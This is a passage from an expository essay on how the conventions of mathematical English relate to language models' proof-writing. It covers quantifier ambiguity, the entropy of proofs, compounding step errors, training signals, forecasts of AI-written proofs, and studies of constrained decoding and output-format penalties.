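Some common wordings still have two readings. "If f(x) = 0 for any x, then f is zero everywhere" is true if "any" means "every". It is false if "any" means "some", as in "if any guest is late", because f(x) = x is zero only at x = 0. Hodges also found that "may" and "any" together can reverse the order in which a reader interprets the parts of a sentence. When a company warns that nut traces may be found in any of its products, readers understand that each product may contain its own traces, not that a single trace may be in all of them. He found an algebra exercise that relies on the same reversal.

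The order of "every" and "there is" causes more serious trouble. "There is an integer greater than n for every integer n" is true if each n can have its own larger integer, but false if a single integer has to be larger than all of them. The models that confused pointwise with uniform convergence in their university proofs made this kind of mistake.

In some of these cases, mathematicians' habits make the meaning clear. Wells cites a style guide that warns against "All functions have a maximum" because it suggests that they all have the same maximum. But Wells found no mathematician who meant that and doubts that any do.

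Conditions at the end of a formula are harder, as *More About the Languages of Math* shows:

- "x² ≥ x − 1 (x real)" means that the inequality holds for *every* real x.
- "f(b) − f(a) = f′(c)(b − a), c between a and b" means that the equation holds for *some* c. Here f′ is the derivative, or slope, of f. If f(x) = x², a = 0 and b = 2, the equation becomes 4 = 4c, so c has to be 1.

Nothing in the punctuation or grammar separates the two. A reader has to know the mathematics already.

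Mathematicians also write things that are wrong if taken literally, which they call abuse of notation. Avigad's example is a joke. The numbers 0 and 1, with 1 + 1 counted as 0, form "the two-element group". So do 1 and −1 under multiplication. The identity element, which leaves the other element unchanged, is 0 in the first version and 1 in the second. Since both are the identity of "the" two-element group, 0 = 1. Mathematicians avoid this by treating the two versions as the same only for properties they share, but they rarely write that restriction down.

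Even defined words can mislead a reader who moves between texts, because no official body sets mathematical terms. Wells notes that some authors use A ⊂ B to mean that A is part of B and possibly all of it, while others use it only when A is not all of B. A theorem copied from one book to another could therefore become false.

Proofs in English differ most from formal proofs in the reasons they leave out. In *The Design of Mathematical Language*, slides for a talk, Avigad (2021) compares ordinary and Lean versions of the claim that if a prime p divides a positive integer n, then n is at least 2. Most mathematicians would write no more than that, but the Lean proof cites three facts by name: a prime is at least 2, a divisor of a positive integer is no larger than the integer, and 2 ≤ p and p ≤ n together give 2 ≤ n.

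No convention fixes how many such facts a writer can omit. The word "clearly" only expresses the writer's opinion that a claim needs no argument. When models in the olympiad studies called a crucial step "trivial", they broke no rule of mathematical English. Avigad concludes that checking an informal proof is "far from a mechanical process" and depends on the reader's expertise.

Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who designed a formal language for describing computer systems, argues in *Mathematical Proof Between Generations* (2022) that prose obscures the logic of proofs and leads to errors. His example is the opening sentence of a proof from Michael Spivak's calculus textbook, which has a reputation for rigour. Lamport accepts that the proof is correct but complains that readers must extract it from the prose themselves. One sentence can't show how often prose leads to errors, but it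 does show that a proof in good mathematical style can leave its logic implicit.

### A false proof in perfect mathematical English

A proof can follow every convention and still be wrong:

> Let x be a nonzero number, and let y = x. Then x² = xy. Hence x² − y² = xy − y², so (x + y)(x − y) = y(x − y). Therefore x + y = y. Since y = x, it follows that 2x = x, so 2 = 1.

The mistake is in "Therefore x + y = y", which comes from dividing both sides by x − y. The first sentence makes x − y equal to 0, and dividing by 0 is not allowed.

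The conventions let a reader locate this mistake because they determine what x and y are, what the writer has assumed, and what most of the sentences mean. But they don't require the writer to mention the division or check that it is valid. In general, the conventions determine the objects, the assumptions, the current goal and the meanings of defined words, apart from ambiguities like those of "any". They don't determine whether each step follows or how much of the argument the writer has to show.

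## Why might those rules make proofs easier for a language model?

The conventions of mathematical English probably make the next word of a proof easier to predict, but nobody has shown that they make a proof easier to get right. The argument that they do has four premises:

1. Proofs use few sentence forms, so a model can predict the next word more easily than in other prose.
2. Every term unfolds by definition until it reaches a fixed end point, so whether a proof is correct isn't a matter of opinion.
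3. A reader can check a proof one step at a time.
4. Checkable steps give a signal for training, because a grader can reward correct proofs.

Different people have argued for different premises, and nobody seems to have defended all four together. *A fully automatic problem solver with human-style output* supports the premise about sentence forms. It says that proofs are considerably simpler for a computer to write than English in general, mainly because their rhetorical structure is so simple, but it was describing a program that filled in templates for easy proofs, not a trained model. The premise about end points comes from *Bad at Arithmetic, Promising at Math*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The premise about step-by-step checking goes back to Hilbert's definition of a proof, which Nesterov restates, as a list in which each line depends only on the axioms and earlier lines. Shao and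 colleagues relied on something like the last premise when they trained DeepSeekMath-V2, but they made no claim about the conventions of English.

### Predictability in bits

If a model gives probability p to the word that comes next, the surprise is −log₂ p bits, and entropy is the average surprise. For example, the surprise is 1 bit for a word with probability 1/2, 2 bits for a word with probability 1/4, and 0 bits for a word that was certain.

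Suppose a proof has reached "Suppose n is", and the model gives "even" a probability of 1/2, "odd" 1/4, "prime" 1/8 and "positive" 1/8. The entropy is

½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits.

If a novel has reached "She opened the" and 16 words are equally likely to come next, the entropy is 4 bits. Some researchers instead report perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the entropy. In the first case, perplexity is about 3.4, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.4 equally likely words. For the novel, it is 16.

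Nobody knows the true probabilities of the words in a real text, so researchers use a model's probabilities instead and average the surprisal of the words that occur. They usually call the result entropy too.

### How predictable are proofs?

Most of the early measurements are of formal proofs. *On the Naturalness of Proofs* (Hellendoorn, Devanbu and Alipour, 2018) used 9.8 million tokens of proofs from 17 projects in Coq, a proof assistant like Lean, and 108 million tokens of logged proof steps from another, HOL Light. A simple model that predicts each token from only the few before it had an entropy of 3.52 bits per token on Coq and 2.49 on HOL Light. Such models typically have an entropy of 6 to 8 bits on natural language. This means the model assigned the typical Coq token a probability of about 1 in 11, whereas such models typically assign a token of ordinary prose between 1 in 64 and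 1 in 256.

The figures fell to 2.28 and 1.28 bits when the model also tracked sequences from earlier in the same file. Proofs are evidently very repetitive, partly because they keep citing the same lemmas. With this addition, the model's first suggestion for the next Coq token was right 70% of the time.

These comparisons depend on how each language divides into tokens. A language with many routine symbols averages fewer bits per token, even if its interesting parts are just as hard to predict. The HOL Light logs had only 1,837 distinct tokens, mainly because they no longer contained variable names. But a small vocabulary can't explain the whole result, since even 1,000 tokens used at random would take about 10 bits each to encode.

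*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest measurement for mathematical English. It uses bits per character, which allows fairer comparisons between models that divide text differently, and material from June to October 2023, to avoid text the models had trained on. The table shows three of the models tested.

| Text | Llama-2-7b | Llama-2-70b | Qwen-72b |
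|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 0.612 | 0.527 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics papers | 0.500 | 0.429 | 0.415 |
| Python code | 0.354 | 0.287 | 0.256 |

All 19 general-purpose models in the study predicted mathematics papers better than web pages but worse than code. Llama-2-70b used 19% fewer bits per character on mathematics papers than on web pages. This modestly supports the premise about sentence forms. The papers contain introductions and formulas as well as proofs, so these figures don't measure how much of the difference comes from words like "let" and "suppose".

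Other kinds of writing are predictable too. In *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora*, Casalnuovo, Sagae and Devanbu (2018) investigated why code is so repetitive. In one test they removed the words that a language's grammar fixes, such as "if" and "for" in Java, and in another they gave language models the grammatical structure of both Java and English. Java was still more repetitive than English, so part of the repetition must come from programmers' choices. The researchers suggest that people fall back on familiar forms when a text takes effort to write and read. Legal English, technical English and the English of foreign learners showed similar repetition, which fits this explanation without proving it. Mathematicians may well fall back on familiar forms too, but a repetitive style doesn't make a proof correct.

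### Predictable and false

Entropy measures how predictable the words are, and a false sentence can be entirely predictable. A model trained on a file that repeated "2 + 2 = 5" a million times would predict the next line with near certainty. A true continuation can also be hard to predict. The answer to 7,919 × 6,841 is 54,173,879, but a model that hasn't done the multiplication might assign equal probability to all nine possible first digits. The correct digit, 5, would then have a surprisal of 3.2 bits.

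A proof can average few bits per word even if its most important words are hard to predict. Suppose encoding a proof takes 0.1 bits for each of 90 stock words and 8 bits for each of 10 others. The average is only 0.89 bits per word, yet the proof may depend entirely on those 10 words. In the proof about odd squares, a model that has read a few textbooks can easily predict "there exists an integer such that", but the conventions don't help it with the hard part, which is finding 2k² + 2k.

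*Mixture-of-Skills* (2024), a paper on choosing training data, reports a similar mismatch. Its three small models generally had lower perplexity on mathematics than on the other kinds of text. But by the paper's measure of difficulty, mathematics was hard for them to learn and ordinary language tasks were easy.

Machine-checked proofs can also be statistically unusual. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) compared 96 projects from OpenAI's collection of Lean proofs with Lean's main library. The mix of steps in OpenAI's proofs differed from the library's 5.8 times as much as random samples of the library differed from the rest of it. The ratio was still at least 3.4 after Aryal collapsed the parts that automated tactics had produced. Some of this gap may come from differences in subject, which Aryal didn't control for.

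*Proof Perplexity* (Das and Banerjee, 2026) studied one Lean proof by Claude, which shows that two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on a certain line. It measured the perplexity of steps rather than words. A step counts as surprising if an automated prover can't easily rebuild it from Lean's library, or if its structure is unlike anything there. The proof scored 388 out of 501. That score overstates how original the proof is, since an inequality from 1937 also received the maximum surprise only because it wasn't in the library. But a proof can be very surprising by this measure and still be accepted by Lean.

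Huang and colleagues found that models that predicted mathematics papers better also scored higher on mathematics questions. Across the general-purpose and mathematical models they tested, the correlation between bits per character and scores was −0.95. This compares different models on the same text, so it doesn't show that the sentences a given model finds more predictable are more likely to be true. The questions also mostly tested final answers, not proofs.

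### Definitions that reach an end

*Bad at Arithmetic, Promising at Math*, a 2022 post by a mathematician, compares how people unpack mathematical words and ordinary ones. "Odd" means "equal to 2k + 1 for some integer k". We can define integers using whole numbers, and whole numbers using sets, where 0 is the empty set ∅, 1 is {∅} and 2 is {∅, {∅}}. The unpacking stops at the axioms of set theory. The post's ordinary example is a "lush" tree. "Lush" might mean green, wet and healthy, and "healthy" might mean something about the bark and leaves, but there is no fixed place to stop.

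Mathematics has an advantage over fields such as literary criticism because two graders who disagree about whether a conclusion follows can keep replacing terms with their definitions, and at most one of them is right. But they first have to agree on what the sentences mean, and ambiguous words such as "any" can prevent that.

But a determinate answer can still be hard to find, and a model that can unpack a definition won't necessarily do so. This objection appears in the post itself. Mathematicians rarely think in terms of sets. They treat a ring (a system with addition and multiplication, such as the integers) as an object with familiar properties, much as they treat a tree. A model trained on their writing could learn which properties usually go together without being able to unpack their definitions. It might write "An excellent Cohen-Macaulay domain is normal", which sounds right but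 is false.

A standard counterexample is the set of all polynomials in t that have no t term, such as 1 + 3t² and t³. Multiplying two of them never produces a t term, so they form a ring. The ring is a domain, meaning that two nonzero elements never multiply to zero, and it also meets the technical conditions "excellent" and "Cohen–Macaulay". A normal domain must contain every fraction of its elements that solves a polynomial equation with leading coefficient 1 and its other coefficients in the domain. The fraction t³/t² equals t, which solves x² − t² = 0, but t isn't in the ring, so the ring is not normal.

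Someone who writes out the definition of "normal" can find this counterexample with one fraction, but knowing only that "excellent", "Cohen–Macaulay" and "normal" often occur together gives no reason to look for it. Current models are much better at mathematics than ChatGPT was in 2022 and can often write out the definition and test it. When they do, the benefit comes from that extra work rather than from the wording of the original sentence.

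### A hundred steps in a row

If a proof has n steps, each correct with probability p independently of the others, the whole proof is correct with probability pⁿ. The table shows how quickly this probability falls as n grows, even when p is close to 1.

| Chance that each step is correct | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
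| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Step-by-step checking is the usual reply to the argument that language models can't write long proofs. Suppose a model gets 1% of its steps wrong, a check catches nine out of ten of these errors, and the model repairs every error the check catches. The error rate per step falls to 0.1%, and the chance that a 100-step proof is correct rises from 37% to 90%.

The calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent, but they tend to cluster in difficult proofs. Suppose half of a model's proofs contain no errors and the other half have a 2% chance of an error at each step. The average is still 1%, but now

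½ × 1 + ½ × 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 57%

of the 100-step proofs are correct. In the extreme case where one proof in 100 is wrong at every step and the others are perfect, 99% are correct. If every proof has exactly one wrong step, none is correct. An average error rate per step therefore can't tell us how often whole proofs are right unless we also know how the errors are distributed.

One error can cause others. *Bad at Arithmetic, Promising at Math* reports a conversation with ChatGPT about the numbers from 0 to 31, with arithmetic that starts again at 0 after 31. Sixteen of these numbers have a multiplicative inverse, but ChatGPT said that 32 did. After a correction, it listed the right 16 numbers but kept a conclusion that depended on there being 32. The paper calls such errors "sticky" because correcting the premise doesn't always correct the conclusions drawn from it.

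A more recent example comes from *The spiky mathematical intelligence of LLMs* by Vatter, a mathematics professor who gives first-year students this problem: if you choose n + 1 numbers from 1 to 2n + 1, prove that two of them have no common factor greater than 1. ChatGPT-5-Instant, a fast model that answered without long working-out, almost always began with the groups {1, 2}, {3, 4}, and so on up to {2n − 1, 2n}, with 2n + 1 left over. If both numbers in a pair are chosen, they are consecutive, so they have no common factor greater than 1. Otherwise, the chosen numbers are 2n + 1 and one number from each pair. The model sometimes finished this case by claiming that an odd number never shares a factor with an even one, which is false because 9 and 6 are both divisible by 3.

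The correct ending is short. The choice must include 1 or 2, and 2n + 1 has no common factor with either. In dozens of attempts, Vatter never saw the fast model find it. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, 24 failures in a row would happen only about 8% of the time, so the attempts probably failed for a common reason.

The version of ChatGPT-5 that reasons for longer usually solved the problem in a couple of minutes. Judging by the summaries of its reasoning, it began with one of the same faulty proofs, found the flaw, tried to repair it, gave up, and started again with a different approach. The formula pⁿ, which gives the chance that every step of the first attempt was correct, is a poor guide to whether the final proof is correct, because the model could check its work and discard a whole line of argument.

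Checking one step at a time has limits too. If the writer leaves out a step, no one can check that step until someone supplies it. A proof can also miss a case or prove the wrong statement even if every sentence in it is correct.

### A signal for training

The premise about training has the most support as a claim about mathematics but the least as a claim about English. The reward can come from a correct final answer, as it did for DeepSeek-R1, or from Lean's kernel. Neither method needs a proof in good mathematical English, so the training signal doesn't depend on the conventions.

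The conventions would matter if they helped graders of prose proofs, like the one used to train DeepSeekMath-V2, make fewer mistakes. A proof that states its assumptions explicitly ought to be easier to grade than one that leaves them vague. To test this, researchers could take a set of correct and incorrect proofs, rewrite each in looser English with the same mathematics, and compare how accurately a grader judges each version. They could then train one model on each version. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

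The conventions could even make grading harder, because a wrong proof can follow them as well as a correct one. Vatter describes a phase in which students imitate the vocabulary and structure of proofs but lose track of what the logical steps achieve, and he calls the result "proof-shaped filler". Confusion is often visible in ordinary prose, but a model that has learned mathematical style can make a confused argument look like a proof. If a grader rewards the style, training will make such arguments more common.

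### Conventions that communicate

In *Models Can and Should Embrace the Communicative Nature of Human-Generated Math*, Boguraev, Lipkin and colleagues (2024) give a different reason why mathematical conventions are useful to models. They argue that people write mathematics for other people, so their choices of wording and order carry information beyond the logical content. For example, 3x + 9 and 3(x + 3) are equal, but a writer who chooses the second probably wants the reader to notice the factor of 3. "Let ε be a large integer" is logically fine, but mathematicians expect ε to be a small positive number. On this view, a system that translates everything into pure logic loses information that readers use.

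Their first experiment tested whether GPT-4o treats the two sides of an equation alike. The researchers generated 1,000 pairs of equations, in five sets of 200. Each pair was one equation written both ways round, such as 2x + 3 = x + 7 and x + 7 = 2x + 3. The researchers had GPT-4o write a school word problem for each equation and then, in a separate request, recover the equation from the word problem. It gave the original equation 52% of the time, the reversed one only 0.1% of the time, and some other equation in the remaining cases.

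So the word problems preserved the direction of the equation, which a purely symbolic solver would ignore. But this may not show much about intentions. A word problem for 2x + 3 = x + 7 might say that Ana has two boxes of pencils and three loose pencils, and that Ben has the same total, with one box and seven loose pencils. Anyone who translates that into an equation in the order it's written will begin with Ana's pencils. GPT-4o could preserve the order without representing why a writer might have chosen it.

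The second experiment was about the order of steps. It used ten examples from an earlier study in which Mirin and Dawkins showed mathematicians familiar rules and derivations in unusual orders to see whether they would object. Six were one-line rules, such as x(y + z) = xy + xz, and four were longer chains of equations. Boguraev and colleagues put the expressions in every possible order, which gives 120 versions for a chain of five different expressions. They measured the average surprise per token for four small models, two of them trained specifically on mathematics.

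The models preferred the natural order in nine of the ten examples. In seven of these, it was the least surprising order for every model, and in the other two only a few similar orders did better. The exception was the product rule from calculus, written as fg′ + f′g = (fg)′. Mathematicians in the earlier study had also found this version odd, because it used f and g instead of f(x) and g(x). When the researchers changed the notation, the models preferred the natural order there too. The mathematical models showed no significantly stronger preference than the general ones.

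These results fit the communicative account, but repetition could explain them just as well. Textbooks print the distributive law as x(y + z) = xy + xz far more often than the other way round, so a model would learn to expect that order even if writers communicated nothing by it. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need unfamiliar examples in which the more helpful order is not the more common one.

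The two accounts also concern different kinds of success. Determinate definitions and checkable steps are supposed to help a model write correct proofs, while communicative conventions help it write proofs that people can follow. Boguraev and colleagues accept that model-written proofs may be wrong, and ask only that efforts to correct errors don't make the proofs harder to read.

### The 2022 forecasts for 2030

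The author of *Bad at Arithmetic, Promising at Math* made three forecasts about what would appear by 2030 in a pure mathematics journal "of reasonable quality":

- a paper on a topic chosen by an AI, with some AI-suggested examples and theorems but mainly human-written proofs (95%)
- a correct proof written mainly by an AI, with at most minor human editing (30%)
- a correct and original paper written wholly by an AI, on a topic that the AI chose (less than 1%)

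The 30% forecast now looks too low. In May 2026, an OpenAI model settled Erdős's 1946 geometry question about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote that no earlier AI-generated proof had come close to the standard of a top journal. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* quotes him as saying that if a human had submitted the work, he would have accepted it "without any hesitation" for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal.

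The forecast may already have come true, depending on what counts as the proof. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that, according to the company Axiom Math, five leading journals had accepted papers containing proofs by its system. Researchers gave the system a problem in ordinary language, which it translated into Lean and proved there. People then wrote the articles. Axiom Math's *Primes* describes one such result as "a proof written by a machine", which is fair only if the proof is the Lean file rather than the published prose. Because the system wrote in Lean, these acceptances are little evidence that the conventions of English helped.

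The condition about minor editing has been harder to meet. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a 60-year-old problem from Erdős's collection, but heise online's *Creative solution* reports that the mathematician Jared Lichtman found its raw output quite poor. An expert had to work out what the output meant.

The forecast of under 1% is for an AI that also chooses the topic. In October 2026, Dolores-Cuenca still treated this as a future possibility in *A new type of paper mill*. He warned that a group might train one program to find important questions and pass them to others that try to answer them. Even if only a small percentage of attempts succeeded, the group could produce research papers in bulk.

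Journals might not accept such papers, however good the mathematics. According to *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations that drew on more than 600 replies from mathematicians, one of the field's most important norms is that authors understand their argument, have checked it themselves and take full responsibility for it. A paper with no human author who has done this would break that norm. The forecast could therefore be right because of publishing rules, even if models become able to write the paper.

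## Do models do better when their output is restricted?

Restricting a model's output helps most when the restriction rules out invalid steps, or when another program fills in the steps that a simplified language leaves out. It can also make a model perform worse, usually because the model has to reason inside a rigid format. Nobody seems to have tested whether requiring a model to write in a strict form of mathematical English makes its proofs correct more often, so the evidence comes from related cases, such as symbolic logic, a simplified proof language and problems with short answers.

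### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding restricts which tokens a model may produce next, without changing the model. At each step:

1. The model gives a probability to every possible next token.
2. A rule removes the tokens that would break it.
3. The computer divides the remaining probabilities by their total, so that they add up to 1 again, and draws a token from them.

Suppose a proof has reached "so n² is", and the model gives "odd" a probability of 50%, "clearly" 25%, "therefore" 15% and "even" 10%. If a rule allows only "odd" and "even", which total 60%, the probability of "odd" rises to 50/60, or 83%, but the probability of "even" also rises, to 10/60, or 17%. The rule would have to depend on the mathematics to exclude "even".

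Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that this procedure can't lower the chance of a correct answer if the correct answer obeys the rule and the reasoning before it stays the same. Let Z₁, Z₂, …, Z_T be the totals that remain after the second step at each token of the correct answer. Then

new probability = old probability / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T),

and none of the totals is greater than 1.

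The improvement can be tiny, though, because the rule only removes tokens that break it immediately. Suppose a model is about to cite a theorem, and the rule allows only Fermat's little theorem and Euler's theorem. The model gives "Fermat's" a probability of 90% and "Euler's" 10%. After "Fermat's", it gives "last theorem" 99% and "little theorem" 1%. After "Euler's", it gives "theorem" 90%.

Without the rule, the model would cite Euler's theorem 9% of the time and Fermat's little theorem 0.9% of the time. With the rule, it still begins with "Fermat's" 90% of the time and then has to continue with "little theorem". If Euler's theorem is the right one, the chance of citing it rises only from 9% to 10%. Choosing between the two complete citations in proportion to their original probabilities would raise it to 91%. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, note that this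 method is too slow to carry out exactly, so researchers approximate it.

Restricting a model's output can affect its score in three ways that are easy to confuse. It can remove wrong options. It can make the output easier to check, even if the reasoning is no better. The restricted form may also be more familiar from the training data, which would raise the score, or less familiar, which would lower it. An experiment isolates one of these effects only if it holds the other two fixed.

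### Making a model cite the right theorems

*NATURALPROVER* (Welleck, Liu and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to constrain proofs in English. The researchers trained versions of the 2020 model GPT-3 on about 12,500 proofs from the website ProofWiki. Some versions also received the titles of relevant theorems and definitions, taken from either a search program or the human-written proof. In the last version, a constraint encouraged the model to cite every title it received. Fifteen mathematics students rated the results on 100 theorems.

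| Version | Correct proofs | Steps with a citation error | Steps with an equation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No titles | 13% | 31% | 33% |
| Titles from a search program | 24% | 24% | 38% |
| Titles from the human proof | 24% | 26% | 36% |
| Titles from the human proof, plus the constraint | 32% | 24% | 29% |

The titles seem to have added 11 percentage points and the constraint another 8. To apply the constraint, the program sampled several candidates for each step and kept those that scored best on a combination of how many of the titles the proof had used and how probable the text was under the model. This didn't remove any tokens, and sampling more candidates can improve a proof even without a rule about citations.

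The errors suggest that this happened. The constraint reduced citation errors by only about 2 points but equation errors by 7, and it isn't obvious how a rule about citations would fix an equation. The model also already cited most of the listed theorems without the constraint. The students didn't rate a version with the extra sampling but no reward for citations, so the experiment doesn't isolate the constraint's effect. With only 100 theorems, a gap of 8 points could also be due to chance.

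Giving the model the titles had a clearer benefit. It reduced the share of citations to nonexistent theorems from about 18% to under 3%, even before the constraint was applied. A list of permitted theorems could still be useful, since the First Proof referees found invented citations in proofs from 2026, but it can't stop a model from misusing a real theorem.

### Removing invalid steps

Ma and Hu (2025), in *Logically Constrained Decoding*, used a rule that does take the logic into account. Their proofs are in symbols and have only one kind of step, called resolution: from "A or x" and "B or not x", conclude "A or B". For example, here is the claim that two pigeons can each have the only hole to themselves:

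- The first pigeon is in the hole.
- The second pigeon is in the hole.
- The first pigeon isn't in the hole, or the second isn't.

The first and third statements give "The second pigeon isn't in the hole", which contradicts the second statement. So the claim is false.

As the model writes, a program keeps a list of everything assumed or proved so far and works out every statement that one more step could add. It then blocks any token that can't be part of such a statement, so the model can choose only among valid steps. The model can also write comments, which are not restricted.

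Nine small open models each made 50 attempts to prove that three pigeons don't fit into two holes. Without the rule restricting their output, none of the 450 attempts succeeded, and with it, all of them did. The models and the task were the same in both conditions, so the experiment isolates the benefit of removing wrong options.

The perfect score overstates the models' skill. The puzzle has six variables, one for each pairing of three pigeons with two holes. Each variable can appear in a statement, appear negated or be left out, so there are only 3⁶ = 729 possible statements. The program can also forbid repeats, in which case even random valid steps will eventually reach a contradiction. A comparison with random steps would show how much the models contributed.

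Ma and Hu also had the models play chess against Stockfish, a strong chess program. Without a rule, the models attempted an illegal move in 897 of 900 games. With a rule, they made no illegal moves but lost 898 games and drew the other two. Similarly, a model can write only valid steps and fail to prove the theorem.

With four pigeons and three holes, there were too many valid steps for the program to handle. Ma and Hu then stopped the models from adding needless parts to a statement, and Qwen2.5-7B completed proofs ranging from 126 to 627 statements. Without this restriction, ChatGPT-5 took 74 valid steps on the same problem and then incorrectly reported a contradiction.

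This method would be much harder to apply to English, where one sentence can skip several steps and no program can list all the valid next sentences. A compromise is to constrain only part of the text. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) describes LogicGuide, a system in which the model labels some passages as objects, axioms or inferences, and an external prover restricts the inferences to valid ones.

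### English that a computer can parse

A controlled natural language is a subset of a natural language with an exact grammar that a computer can parse. Naproche is a system that checks mathematics written in a controlled form of English. Diproche is a related system for teaching beginners to write proofs, and Verbose Lean lets students write Lean proofs in sentences that resemble English. In the style of Naproche, the proof about odd squares might look like this:

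> **Theorem.** Let n be an odd integer. Then n² is odd.
>
> **Proof.** Take an integer k such that n = 2k + 1. Then n² = 4k² + 4k + 1. Hence n² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1. Therefore n² is odd. Qed.

A reader who had never heard of Naproche could follow this. In Naproche, "Take" introduces k and requires a proof that such an integer exists, which follows from the definition of "odd". Each later sentence is a claim that an automated prover tries to derive from what came before. If the prover can't fill a gap, the system rejects the step, even if a mathematician would find it obvious.

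Constrained decoding with a controlled grammar wouldn't prevent the false proof that 2 = 1, because the proof would need hardly any changes to fit the grammar. But the prover would stop at the division by x − y, because it couldn't show that x − y isn't 0.

Very little is known about how well language models write in these languages. There seems to be no published comparison of one model's success rate in ordinary and controlled English. The closest evidence is about translating English statements into symbolic logic for a separate program to solve. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Makes Large Language Models Better Logical Parsers* (2025) reports that translations were consistently more accurate in both form and meaning when the model was forced to follow a grammar. The grammar could also replace worked examples in the prompt, which was especially useful for smaller models. But translating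 a few given sentences is much easier than finding a proof.

### A proof language with ten operations

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Proof Language for Neural Theorem Proving over Isabelle/HOL*, designed a language around the steps of informal proofs. It works with Isabelle, a proof assistant like Lean. Isabelle's usual language, Isar, contains English words such as "have" and "hence", but it has many ways to do the same thing, including at least 11 constructs for passing facts from one step to another. The new language, Minilang, has ten core operations. The main part of the proof about odd squares would look roughly like this:

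```
CONSIDER k where "n = 2*k + 1" END
CHOOSE "2*k^2 + 2*k"
END
```

`CONSIDER` introduces k, and `CHOOSE` supplies the witness for n², as `use` does in Lean. `END` passes a claim to Sledgehammer, an automated prover, without giving a reason for it, so Sledgehammer has to find one.

Xu and colleagues translated about 290,000 Isar proofs into Minilang. They trained two small models separately on each language, without constrained decoding. The table shows how many of 2,962 theorems one model proved in a single attempt. The other model's results were similar.

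| Automated prover | Isar | Minilang | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved Sledgehammer | 63.9% | 69.1% | +5.2 points |
| Standard Sledgehammer | 45.7% | 59.9% | +14.2 points |
| None | 40.2% | 35.5% | −4.7 points |

In the first two rows, the Isar proofs also used Sledgehammer to prove steps wherever possible. Xu and colleagues report an advantage of about 20 points for Minilang, but they compare Minilang using the improved prover with Isar using the standard one. For this model, that gap is 69.1 − 45.7 = 23.4 points. Switching from Isar to Minilang adds 14.2 points with the standard prover, but only 5.2 with the improved one.

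The comparisons within each row are more informative. Easier checking can't explain the differences, because Isabelle checks the proofs in both languages. Both models had seen Isabelle proofs in pretraining but no Minilang, so familiarity should have favoured Isar. Minilang's design therefore seems to have helped when a prover was available.

Fewer grammatical mistakes accounted for at most a tenth of the gain. Most of the gain came from fewer failed proof operations and from Sledgehammer proving a larger share of the intermediate claims. The simpler language apparently led the models to break proofs into better steps.

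Without a prover, Minilang did worse than Isar. The models then had to justify every claim themselves, and each Minilang tactic applies to only one goal at a time, whereas a single Isar tactic can finish several. In 37% of the failures, the model ended its proof with goals still unproved. A language that omits routine reasoning works only if something else can supply it, and for an informal proof the reader has to supply it.

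### Formats that lower reasoning scores

Many programs need a model's answer in a fixed format such as JSON, which puts each piece of information in a labelled field. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) tested several levels of restriction and found that strict formats could lower scores on reasoning tasks but raise them on tasks where the model only had to choose from a list. For example, Gemini 1.5 Flash did much better on medical diagnosis questions when it had to answer in JSON. When a model first answered in ordinary language and a second step put the answer into the format, it usually scored about the same as with no format.

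*CRANE* (2025) gives a theoretical reason for this. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so a rule that allows only a short answer also limits the total computation. If the length of its working is unlimited, the model can in principle simulate any computer program by writing down the program's state after every step. *CRANE* therefore widens the grammar to allow free reasoning first and applies the strict rules only to the final answer.

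A strict format could lower scores by making the model reason worse, either because the prompt asks for the format or because constrained decoding removes tokens the model would otherwise have written. Lee and colleagues separated these two effects by giving six open-weight models the same prompt with and without constrained decoding. The request for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and constrained decoding lowered it by another 1.6. Of 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant effect, 36 already showed it without constrained decoding.

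One of the formats was LaTeX, the typesetting language mathematicians use for their papers. Asking for a LaTeX document, without constrained decoding, lowered all six models' accuracy on competition mathematics by 4 to 25 points. The most reliable remedy was to let the model answer freely and then have it reformat the answer. Compared with writing in the format from the start, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and lowered it in two.

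### Does the penalty persist in newer models?

The performance loss from restricting a model's output has shrunk, and for some models it has disappeared. Lee and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano lost almost no performance, on average, when the prompt asked for a format. On logic puzzles, they often did better with a format than without one.

But constrained decoding still lowered GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy on competition mathematics by 59 points when the format was XML, while JSON made hardly any difference. The model filled the answer field with placeholders, such as a promise to solve the problem by algebra. An older model, GPT-5 nano, scored 87% with the same XML prompt and constraint, so XML itself can't be the whole problem. Lee and colleagues think GPT-5.4 nano's training had prepared it for JSON but not for other formats, though nobody outside OpenAI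 can check the training data.

The size of the format matters too. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) used a long JSON template with fields for the known values, the approach, every step and a check of each step. With this template, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on 100 hard competition problems fell from 88.7% to 52.5%. When the prompt asked for the same information in ordinary prose, accuracy was 80.7%.

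Haiku lost accuracy mostly because nearly half of its JSON answers were cut off at the length limit. When the limit was four times as long, its accuracy recovered to 84.0%. A short template with one field for reasoning caused no loss, which explains why Lee and colleagues, who also used short templates, found no penalty for the same model. GPT-4o mini, an older model, lost 28 points with the long template even though none of its answers were cut off.

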